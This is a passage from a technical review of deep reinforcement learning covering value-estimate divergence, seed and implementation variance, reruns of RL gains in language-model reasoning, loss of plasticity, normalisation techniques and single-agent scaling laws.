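With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 0.01 / 1.99, or about 0.5%. To meet the condition, updates elsewhere can have at most about one two-hundredth of the effect of an estimate's own updates. Achiam and colleagues call this extremely restrictive and think ordinary neural networks are unlikely to meet it. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so linear on-policy learning can violate it and still converge under the 1997 theorem.

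The analysis is more useful for finding causes of failure. Achiam and colleagues list four:

- The step size is so large that the approximation in the formula no longer holds.
- The step size is smaller but still makes estimates overshoot their targets.
- Updates spill over too strongly onto other estimates.
- The data leave out some actions, whose estimates then change only through spillover.

If updates to other estimates also raise the estimate for an action that never appears in the data, no reward corrects it. Targets that rely on that estimate then rise too, and the next updates can push it higher still, creating a feedback loop.

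To test its analysis, "Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning" introduced PreQN, which adjusts each batch of updates to cancel the spillover between value estimates in that batch. PreQN learned stably on five simulated robot tasks without a target network, but it ran more than 50% slower than a standard method. The networks in these tests used sine activations, which produced little spillover. With the more common ReLU activations, PreQN occasionally diverged. Reducing the step size prevented this but also lowered performance. Spillover is probably a cause of divergence, but cancelling it within a batch doesn't control the estimates outside that batch.

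### Conflicting results on network size

On Atari, larger networks diverged more often under plain Q-learning, but on the small tasks they were more stable. Measurements by Achiam and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile these results. In untrained networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units, they measured spillover as the amount an update changed other estimates relative to the one being updated. This ratio tended to rise with depth but had no clear relation to width. Updates tended to change their own estimates more in wider networks, which makes those networks more likely to overshoot at the same step size.

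Van Hasselt and colleagues kept the step size the same while making every hidden layer eight times wider, so their largest networks may have overshot more often. Fu and colleagues fitted the network to fixed targets in each round, so an overshoot had less opportunity to affect the next target, and the extra capacity mainly allowed a closer fit. None of the three experiments tested this explanation directly, and their tasks also differed.

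Both groups found that larger networks earned higher returns. They disagree only about whether size makes the estimates more stable, and the answer seems to depend on how the learner computes its targets.

### Many updates from little experience

The DQN variants made one update for every four actions. When experience is hard to collect, engineers may make many updates per action to learn more from each one. Fu and colleagues found that an intermediate number of updates worked best, and attributed the poor results with more updates to overfitting.

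Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, found evidence for another cause. They gave soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains a policy alongside its critics, 1,000 random transitions from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. They then performed up to 100,000 updates without adding data. The value estimates diverged even on those transitions, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. Learning later resumed in many runs, but only after a lot of new experience had corrected the critic's inflated estimates.

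The runaway growth seems to begin with actions missing from the data. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy close to recorded actions, the estimates grew much less, though still too much. They suspect that Adam's running averages of past updates then amplify the growth. SAC already uses the lower of two critics' estimates to counter overestimation, but this didn't prevent the runaway growth.

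The same problem occurred in ordinary training on a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per action. Runs diverged at arbitrary times, not only near the start, so a study that stops early can miss failures.

Their remedy rescales the vector entering the critic's last layer to length 1, so that only the last layer sets the size of the estimates. An older remedy periodically resets the networks and retrains them on stored data. The rescaled version did about as well with 8 updates per action as the older remedy did with 32. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random play, while the rescaled version performed well even with one update per action. But the rescaled version did slightly worse with 32 updates than with 8. Hussing and colleagues attribute the remaining problems partly to poor exploration.

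### Recent experiments with wide networks

By September 2026, researchers could still easily produce runaway estimates. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 runs with simulated robots, mostly using SAC. The researchers deliberately chose difficult conditions, with critics 2,048 units wide, no normalisation and 2 to 16 updates per action. A guard stopped a run when the average estimate passed a million or the critic's error measure passed 100 million.

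With four updates per action, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on the walking task Walker2d and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant. It stopped none of the 40 runs on three other tasks. Within each task, the runs differed only in their random seeds. In most of the surviving Walker2d runs, the value estimates were still climbing when training ended at 80,000 steps, so longer training would probably have raised the failure rate.

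The growth of the estimates by step 15,000 gave some warning of which runs would later be stopped. In random pairs of one stopped and one surviving run, the stopped run's estimates had grown faster about 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. Stopping suspicious runs early saved about 10% of the computing time on Walker2d.

None of the 24 Walker2d runs with ordinary networks (256 units per layer) and smaller batches triggered the guard within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per action, while all ten runs with the wide networks did. Bu and colleagues changed both the width and the batch size, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, but it shows that a learner can become unstable when engineers enlarge it without changing the design.

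The title's claim that growing estimates are not recoverable should be treated with some caution, because we can't tell whether a run stopped by the guard would have recovered. On Atari, many runs recovered from very high estimates, although they made far fewer updates per action.

Layer normalisation prevented the failures on Walker2d. Bu and colleagues ran each of 32 seeds with and without it, and the guard stopped 17 of the plain runs but none of the normalised ones. However, in the 15 pairs where neither run was stopped, the normalised runs' return was only about a third of the plain runs'. The stability theorem of Gallici and colleagues is consistent with this result.

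Other forms of normalisation also need care. CrossQ, an off-policy method, works without target networks by combining wider layers with *batch normalisation*, which rescales signals using statistics from a batch of data. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) notes that large and variable errors in the estimates often accompany poor performance when learners make many updates per action. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that estimates also depend on which statistics are used. They were much less accurate when the critic scored the current policy's actions with batch normalisation in training mode rather than evaluation mode.

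Runaway estimates also occur when several learners train together on a fixed set of past data. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which larger estimates produce larger updates to both the policy and the critic, and these updates increase the estimates further. Making the policy's updates independent of the scale of the estimates controlled the growth.

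Nearly all of this evidence comes from Atari games, small artificial tasks and simulated bodies, and from methods that learn off-policy from stored data with bootstrapped targets. Because methods like PPO learn mainly from fresh data, soft-divergence rates for DQN are a poor guide to how often those methods fail.

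## Studies of whether results repeat across seeds, settings and tasks

In the 2026 experiments with wide networks, the Walker2d runs that failed differed from the others only in their random seeds. When results vary by seed, how reliable a method looks depends on which runs its developers report. Suppose a method succeeds on 70% of seeds and a laboratory tries five. The method will appear to work 17% of the time if the laboratory requires all five runs to succeed (0.7⁵), 84% of the time if it reports the median run, and 99.8% of the time if it reports the best run (1 − 0.3⁵).

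Averages are fairer but still noisy. Suppose a method succeeds in 70% of runs, and a successful run scores 100 and a failed one 0. Its true average is 70, but two laboratories that each test it on five seeds will get averages at least 40 points apart about 30% of the time. A chance difference that size between two equally good methods could be mistaken for a large improvement.

### Conclusions from a handful of runs

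In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ten times, changing only the seed. They used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, which normally counts as strong evidence of a real difference.

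This shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the most lopsided division will usually show a striking difference between the groups. The result was still worrying, because *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also reported only the best few of their runs.

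Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much reported scores vary from one set of runs to another. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. They repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each algorithm's 100 and calculated the score a paper would have reported from each set. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and reported the median across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating this median reasonably precisely takes 50 to 100 runs. Establishing a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took about 100.

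Some of the published comparisons were also unfair in a way that extra runs can't fix. Most researchers report the score at the end of training, but a few had reported the highest score reached at any point. This was partly why an algorithm called CURL had seemed to beat one called DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way CURL had been scored, DER's result was far above CURL's published one.

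Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number, and calculating it with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, the researcher randomly draws as many scores as there were runs, allowing repeats, and then recalculates the overall score. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Ten runs per game give good intervals because the method pools evidence from all the games, but with only three runs the intervals are too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues also prefer the average of the middle half of the scores to the median, since it needs fewer runs, and they recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score.

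When they applied these tools to published work, many claimed advances looked doubtful. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten. On Procgen, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. However, a small but real improvement would produce a figure like 60%, which means that one run of the new method beats one run of the old method 60% of the time, not that the claim has a 60% chance of being true.

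More runs would help, but they take a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five standard-length runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of training on one GPU. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take about 55 years of GPU time for each algorithm.

### Details that papers leave out

Results can vary more between two implementations of the same algorithm than between random seeds. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using the same hyperparameters and five runs each.

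| Version of TRPO | Average return on Hopper | Average return on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

The OpenAI version of TRPO was the best on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah, where its average was about a tenth of the original version's. A researcher who compared a new method with the OpenAI version on HalfCheetah could have reported a ninefold improvement without improving on TRPO.

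Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) asked in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* whether such details explain why PPO had replaced TRPO. PPO's published innovation is *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. But the standard PPO code contained nine other changes that the PPO paper barely mentioned or omitted, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the step size. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without these changes, tuned each version separately, and trained at least 80 systems for each estimate.

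| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Hopper, the implementation details raised PPO's return by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised it by 5% at most. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO. That comparison may slightly favour TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but kept the standard one for PPO. Still, a forecaster who counted PPO's gains over TRPO as algorithmic progress would have been counting mostly the effects of better engineering.

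Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studied more than 50 such choices by training over 250,000 systems on five simulated bodies. When they set every choice at random, the systems learned little or nothing. This isn't surprising, because if each of 50 choices had a 5% chance of taking a value that prevents learning, only 8% of random combinations would avoid them all. They therefore started from a configuration known to work and varied one group of related choices at a time.

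Starting the policy network's last layer with much smaller weights, a choice that papers rarely mention, had one of the largest effects, raising performance on Humanoid by 66%. Some choices that researchers had thought helpful made no difference or hurt performance, including clipping the value estimates, as the standard PPO code does.

These studies sometimes disagree. Henderson and colleagues found that networks with ReLU activations, or a close variant, usually did best, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues found ReLU the worst option and tanh the best. Henderson and colleagues changed one choice at a time and left the others at their defaults, while Andrychowicz and colleagues varied related choices together and judged each option by the best systems that used it. Each result could be right for the procedure that produced it, so even advice about repeatability may not carry over to a different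 set-up.

### Whether one setting works on several tasks

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the simplest way to measure sensitivity to a hyperparameter, which is to plot performance against its value. If the curve is flat over a wide range, almost any value in that range will do. If it has a narrow peak, a good value may be hard to find. This works for one hyperparameter and one task, but modern algorithms have many hyperparameters. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 3 for Q-learning, 16 for DQN and 34 for Agent57.

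Adkins and colleagues therefore define sensitivity over a whole set of tasks:

sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each task − average score with the best single setting for all tasks

The scores on each task are first rescaled so that 0 and 1 mark the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task. In the following made-up example, setting A is best for the first task, B is best for the second, and C is the best compromise.

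| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With separate tuning, the average is (1.0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95. With a single setting it is 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.25. An engineer who can't tune the algorithm for each task loses about a quarter of its potential performance.

Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to PPO and several variants that normalise some of its signals. They tested each algorithm with 625 settings on five simulated bodies and ran each combination 200 times, for over 4.3 million runs in total. None of the variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity, although other researchers had claimed that some of them made PPO easier to tune. All three ways of normalising the *advantage* (how much better an action did than the critic expected) raised both performance and sensitivity,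 and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than performance did. Some of the apparent progress was therefore a larger gain from tuning.

These figures probably understate how fragile the algorithms are. Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting that made an algorithm diverge more than 10% of the time, and for the rest they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. They also chose the best single setting after seeing results on all five tasks. An engineer with a new task has to choose before seeing any results, so the measure doesn't directly test whether a setting carries over to new tasks.

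Which algorithm does best can also depend on the task. Henderson and colleagues found that, with default settings, DDPG, an off-policy method, averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against TRPO's 1,255, but only 1,632 on Hopper against TRPO's 2,965. Hopper falls over easily, which ends the episode, while HalfCheetah is much more stable. A paper that reported only HalfCheetah would have made DDPG look clearly superior. But Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO's clipped objective did best on four of five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. The five included Ant and Humanoid, which the original PPO paper hadn't used. Normalising the value estimates, however, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly harmful on Walker2d.

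How much this matters depends mostly on how much compute a run takes. The whole study by Adkins and colleagues took about 4.5 years of GPU time, or roughly half a minute per run, so searching hundreds of settings is practical on tasks like theirs, but not if each run trains a large language model.

### Reruns of gains claimed for language models

By early 2025, many groups had published RL methods for improving mathematical reasoning in small language models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested the resulting models under uniform conditions. One popular test, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Running the same model on a different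 computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points.

The next table shows some of their results for models that started from R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from a larger model's reasoning. The two AIME columns average ten test runs, and the last column averages three.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
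| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly, and concluded that the field still lacked a reliable recipe for this kind of training.

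That conclusion seems somewhat too harsh for AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the gains fall within the range of single test runs of R1-Distill, but averages of ten runs vary much less than single runs. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, calculated from their figures, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck in sampling answers. On AIME 2025, which has new problems, the gain was only 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6. STILL-3 probably improved on the older problems without improving much in general.

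RL did better when it started from models without that earlier training. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4 on MATH500, and the gain held up in the retest. But the Qwen developers' existing instruction-tuned version of the model, whose training had also included RL, scored higher in the same retest, at 82.9.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested published models repeatedly but did not train them again, so their results can't show whether a second training run would produce the same gain. Several papers from 2026 report repeated training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* retrained models that write code, and *SD-Search* retrained a model that answers questions with a search tool. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated a fine-tuning run for a model that reasons in Greek.

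| Source | Parameters | Training seeds | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | 3 billion | 5 | 0.8 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 35 billion | 3 | 4.4 |

In the Greek experiment, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. They say it replicates earlier findings on variation in fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence of a problem specific to RL.

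A small standard deviation across three seeds is weak evidence that a result is repeatable. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3. If one run in ten fails badly, there is a 73% chance that none of the three will. Developers also run many of these checks on their own methods. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), for example, introduces a training method called EAPO and reports that its lead on a 4-billion-parameter base model exceeded the variation across three training runs. Three runs are better than one, but an independent group would have less reason to tune EAPO more carefully than its competitors.

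The number of seeds needed to establish a gain rises with the square of the spread in results across seeds and falls with the square of the gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL on language models, calculates that its own runs would need about 16 seeds per method to establish a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These numbers imply a standard deviation of about 5 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the 7-billion-parameter code models, a 2-point gain would need only 4 seeds by the same calculation. Whether a small published gain is believable therefore depends on the spread, which few developers can afford to measure well.

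### How much of the variation comes from function approximation

Poor repeatability has several possible causes, and some are easier to fix than others. A change to the network may take little effort and help on many tasks, while a learner that rarely finds a reward may need a different solution on each task. Weak statistics are a fault in the evaluation rather than the learner. They explain much of what Hochlehnert and colleagues found, since they varied only the tests and kept the models the same.

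Seeds can matter even without function approximation, since they determined how soon the table-based learners in the corridor found the reward. With a neural network, the seed usually also sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, so differences in results between seeds could come from any of these. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore studied sources of randomness separately. Agarwal and colleagues note that GPU calculations can introduce their own randomness, so a run may not be repeatable even with a fixed seed.

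The most informative attempt to find the cause is by Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*. They used an off-policy method that controls simulated bodies from camera images, and chose the five tasks where its results varied most. On the walking task, most of the spread came from a few runs that never learned to walk. They then tested possible causes one at a time:

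- **Starting conditions.** Pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same early experience were hardly more alike than other runs.
- **An unforgiving task.** When they replaced some of a trained policy's actions with random ones, performance declined gradually instead of collapsing.
- **Poor image processing.** Starting with image-processing layers from a successful run left the spread about as large as before.
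- **Too few test episodes.** Variation from testing was small compared with the differences between runs.

In the failed runs, the actions also stayed near −1 or 1, the limits of their range. The policy network's last step uses the tanh function to squeeze each action into this range. If the signal entering the function is 0, a small change in the signal changes the action by the same amount. If the signal is 5, the effect is about 5,500 times weaker. The signals in the failed runs had become so large that the network received almost no information about how to improve.

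Bjorck and colleagues rescaled the vector entering the last layer to length 1, the same remedy that Hussing and colleagues later used against runaway value estimates. Together with other changes, this cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three and raised the average reward. A large part of the variation for this method therefore came from the network's design. Because they developed the remedy on the tasks with the most variable results, the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

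Algorithms that learn from a fixed set of data don't explore, so exploration can't explain variation in their results. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) trained four such algorithms to reach goals in simulated mazes and object-handling tasks. The typical standard deviation in success rate across seeds was only about 5 to 7 percentage points, too small to explain the main differences between hyperparameter settings. This suggests that results can be sensitive to settings even without exploration. How much exploration would add is unknown, because nobody ran the same algorithms on the same tasks while letting them collect new data.

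With language models, RL can be compared to supervised learning, which also uses a large network but needs neither exploration nor bootstrapping. In *SD-Search*, average scores varied across five seeds by 0.8 points for two RL methods and 0.7 for a supervised one. If this is typical, RL adds little to the usual variation in fine-tuning. But the methods also used different training data, and five seeds are too few to establish such a small difference.

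In other cases, the experiments can't separate the possible causes. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network and kept the other settings the same, its return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. Each update changed the larger network's policy about 33 times as much on average, so the failure may have come from a problem with larger networks or just from a step size that no longer suited the network. The smaller starting weights that helped so much on Humanoid make the policy's first actions smaller and less dependent on what it observes. This changes both how the network learns and which states it explores, and Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiment can't show which of the two produced the gain.

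## Experiments with larger networks and longer training

A larger policy network made PPO much worse on Hopper, whereas supervised learning usually improves with network size. When a language model trains only to predict existing text, its error falls smoothly as the network and the training compute grow, along a curve that researchers call a *scaling law*. Developers can fit the curve on small models and estimate how well a much larger one will do. Forecasts that extrapolate from compute depend on something similar holding for RL.

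For a long time RL researchers had little reason to expect larger networks to perform better. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks as the convention in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque at a joint. Researchers in that area mostly looked for better algorithms rather than trying larger networks. *TQL* (2026), which proposes a new design for value networks, still says that larger value networks often perform worse.

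### Why larger value networks often did worse

A value network has to learn from targets and data that keep changing. A larger network can fit each set of targets more closely, but it may also fit errors that later targets no longer contain. Measurements by Achiam and colleagues suggest that wider networks may also overshoot their targets at the same step size.

The last hidden layer of a value network computes a list of numbers, or features, and the value estimate is a weighted sum of them. In *feature collapse*, more and more of these features come to carry the same information. One measure of this is the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent features that a layer has in practice:

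effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the layer's total signal strength that lies along its i-th independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a few independent features may be enough for the current task but can be a poor starting point for learning the next one.

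Units can also stop learning. A ReLU unit outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. If that happens for every example, no training signal passes through the unit and the weights leading into it stop changing. The network's other weights often keep growing, which tends to slow learning. The result is *loss of plasticity*, which means the network can no longer learn new things as well as a freshly initialised one could. RL is especially prone to this because the policy keeps changing the data even when the task stays the same.

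### Loss of plasticity in long runs

Dohare and colleagues first demonstrated the problem without RL. They trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of photograph, such as cats and houses. The photographs came from 1,000 categories, and the tasks did not get harder over time, so a decline in accuracy had to come from the network. An earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

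Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated four-legged ant to move forwards. The policy and the value function each had a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. In one experiment, they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps and averaged the results of 100 runs. PPO performed well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

A second experiment kept the friction constant for 50 million steps in each of 30 runs. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant. PPO's performance also deteriorated on Hopper and Walker. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, so the usual learning curves end just before performance declines.

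The optimiser, Adam, was part of the cause. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and with standard settings the second average reacts much more slowly. Suppose the gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 100. The next update is 3.3 times the usual size with standard settings, but only 0.2 times if both averages use a decay rate of 0.99. Using 0.99 for both made PPO perform much better on the changing floor, but its performance still declined over successive changes.

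An ℓ2 penalty on the weights prevented the decline on the ant task, but only when it was so strong that the policy got stuck at a mediocre level. Dohare and colleagues did better by combining a weaker penalty with *continual backpropagation*, which occasionally resets the units that contribute least to the next layer. A reset unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0, so the network's output hardly changes at first. At the rate they used for PPO, the method replaces about one unit in a 256-unit layer every 39 updates. With this combination, PPO kept improving throughout the 50 million steps. However, performance was sensitive to the replacement rate, which is another setting to tune.

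Off-policy learners that estimate values have the same weakness. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained such systems on a repeating sequence of Atari games, with some experiments lasting 50 days and 2 billion interactions. The systems lost the ability to learn good policies, while fewer of their units remained active and their gradients shrank. One simple change that helped was to have each unit pass on both the positive part of its signal and the negative part with its sign reversed, so that one of the two was nearly always active.

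These experiments show that longer training can make performance collapse, even with PPO. Collapse isn't inevitable, though, since OpenAI's Dota 2 system also used PPO and kept improving over ten months. The size of its network may be one reason. In a supervised test with 100 to 10,000 units per layer, Dohare and colleagues found that smaller networks lost the most plasticity, although even the largest lost some. They also attribute the collapse with constant friction partly to forgetting, because the ant first lost a good policy and then failed to relearn one.

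### Normalisation and residual layers

Nauman and colleagues trained more than 15,000 systems to find out what allows a larger critic to improve performance. Their algorithm, BRO, builds on soft actor-critic and gives the critic about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the average for soft actor-critic. Every fully connected layer includes layer normalisation, which the proof by Gallici and colleagues suggests can stabilise off-policy learning. The layers are grouped into *residual* blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This lets information and training signals pass through a deep network without every layer having to preserve them.

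The next table compares this design with two others on tasks where a simulated dog has to stand or move. Returns can range from 0 to 1,000. The three versions differ only in the network and otherwise use the BRO algorithm. The second design uses *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

| | BRO's network | Spectral normalisation | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
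| Final return | 764 | 74 | 167 |
| Average value estimate | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| Size of the gradient | 36 | 88 | 96,100 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60.3 million |

The plain network's estimates grew uncontrollably, as in the experiments on divergence. Spectral normalisation kept the average estimate moderate, but the normalised network scored even lower than the plain one because it couldn't fit its targets. Bounded estimates are therefore not enough to make a large network useful.

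The architecture also wasn't enough by itself, and performed weakly when Nauman and colleagues put it into ordinary soft actor-critic. Besides the architecture, BRO needed a penalty on large weights, periodic resets of the whole network and a policy that deliberately explores actions with uncertain values. Using the lower of the two critics' estimates, a standard precaution against overestimation, hurt performance with the regularised network. Using their average worked better and didn't cause overestimation.

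They then varied the critic from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters and the number of updates per step from 1 to 15. Performance rose with critic size but levelled off at around 5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. A critic with 26 million parameters and one update per step beat a small critic with 15 updates and took a third of the time. Enlarging the policy network helped little and sometimes hurt performance.

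Several specialised techniques that helped critics with 1 million and 5 million parameters gave no improvement at 26 million. This gives some support to the view that scale can replace ingenuity, but the larger critic was useful only because researchers had already found an architecture that made it trainable.

*SimBa* (2024) proposes another reason these layers help. It measures how slowly the outputs of randomly initialised networks vary as the input changes, and treats slow variation as a sign of simplicity. Residual connections and layer normalisation both made networks simpler in this sense, and simpler designs achieved higher returns on difficult humanoid and dog tasks. A network that starts with smooth estimates may be less likely to fit temporary errors in its targets. But the link between simplicity and returns is a correlation across designs, and layer normalisation could also be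 helping in other ways.

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SimbaV2, a successor to SimBa that limits the network more directly by rescaling both the features and the weight vectors to length 1. Separate learned numbers set the scale. This prevents the steady growth of weights that accompanied loss of plasticity in the ant experiments. Hussing and colleagues used a similar remedy but rescaled only the vector entering the last layer. SimbaV2's residual connections also help keep signals from growing with depth, because they take a weighted average of old and new features instead of adding them.

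### Changing what the network predicts

Value networks usually train by regression, in which the network outputs one number and training reduces the squared difference between that number and a target. The effect on the estimate is proportional to the difference, so a target that is off by 1,000 has 1,000 times the effect of one that is off by 1. With bootstrapping, a few wildly wrong targets can therefore make the network's estimates much worse.

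Classification limits this push. Suppose values must lie between 0 and 100, and the network assigns a probability to each multiple of 10 in that range. A target of 34 becomes a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40, because 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these. No probability can be wrong by more than 1, so the push on each output is limited, and the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities, can't fall outside 0 to 100.

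In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother and colleagues advocated this change as a way to make deep RL scale, and SimbaV2 includes a version of it. The drawback is that engineers have to choose the range in advance. If it is too narrow, the network can't represent high values, and if it is too wide, neighbouring categories are far apart. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards, which makes it easier to choose a suitable range. BRO uses a related method that predicts several points in the distribution of returns. This method helped small critics more than large ones.

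A more radical change is to stop bootstrapping. One *self-supervised* approach takes a state and action from the learner's past experience and trains a network to distinguish a state that really came later in that episode from one chosen at random. To reach a goal, the learner picks the action that makes the goal look most like a real later state. The correct labels are fixed once the episode is over, so training resembles ordinary classification. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) presents very deep networks of this broad kind as a way to gain new goal-reaching abilities. Such methods suit tasks where the aim is to reach a particular state, and are less natural where rewards depend on something else, such as the quality of an essay.

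### A scaling law for single-agent RL

Larger networks can help without the size of the gain being predictable. Game scores make predictability hard to test, because a graph of score against compute can bend for reasons unrelated to the learning method. In StarPilot, a generated shooting game, the player earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. Getting from 5 points to 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but getting from 15 to 20 takes little additional skill.

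Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach that score. They trained systems with PPO and a close relative on three generated games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a simple task of labelling handwritten digits. In all of them, after an initial period of training, they could fit the results with the relation:

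I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α + (E_c / E)^ε

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the task. The other symbols are constants fitted to each task. The first term is the shortfall from a small network, the second is the shortfall from limited experience, and a better system has a smaller total.

For the hard version of StarPilot, the constants are α = 0.453, ε = 0.533, N_c = 0.00455 and E_c = 13.1. With 1.24 million parameters and 200 million interactions, the two terms are 0.000151 and 0.000148, which add up to 0.000299. The table shows how much experience other networks would need to do equally well, according to the relation.

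| Parameters | First term | Left for the second term | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155,000 | 0.000387 | none | never gets there |
| 1.24 million | 0.000151 | 0.000148 | 200 million |
| 9.94 million | 0.000059 | 0.000240 | 81 million |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.000299 | 54 million |

A network eight times as large needs 60% less experience but about 3.2 times as much compute. That trade could be worthwhile where experience is hard to collect, but the savings soon level off, since even an unlimited network would need 54 million interactions. For comparison, Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would take 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many as a person, to reach a score that a person reaches after a few episodes. They note that the comparison isn't fair, because people already know how to recognise objects.

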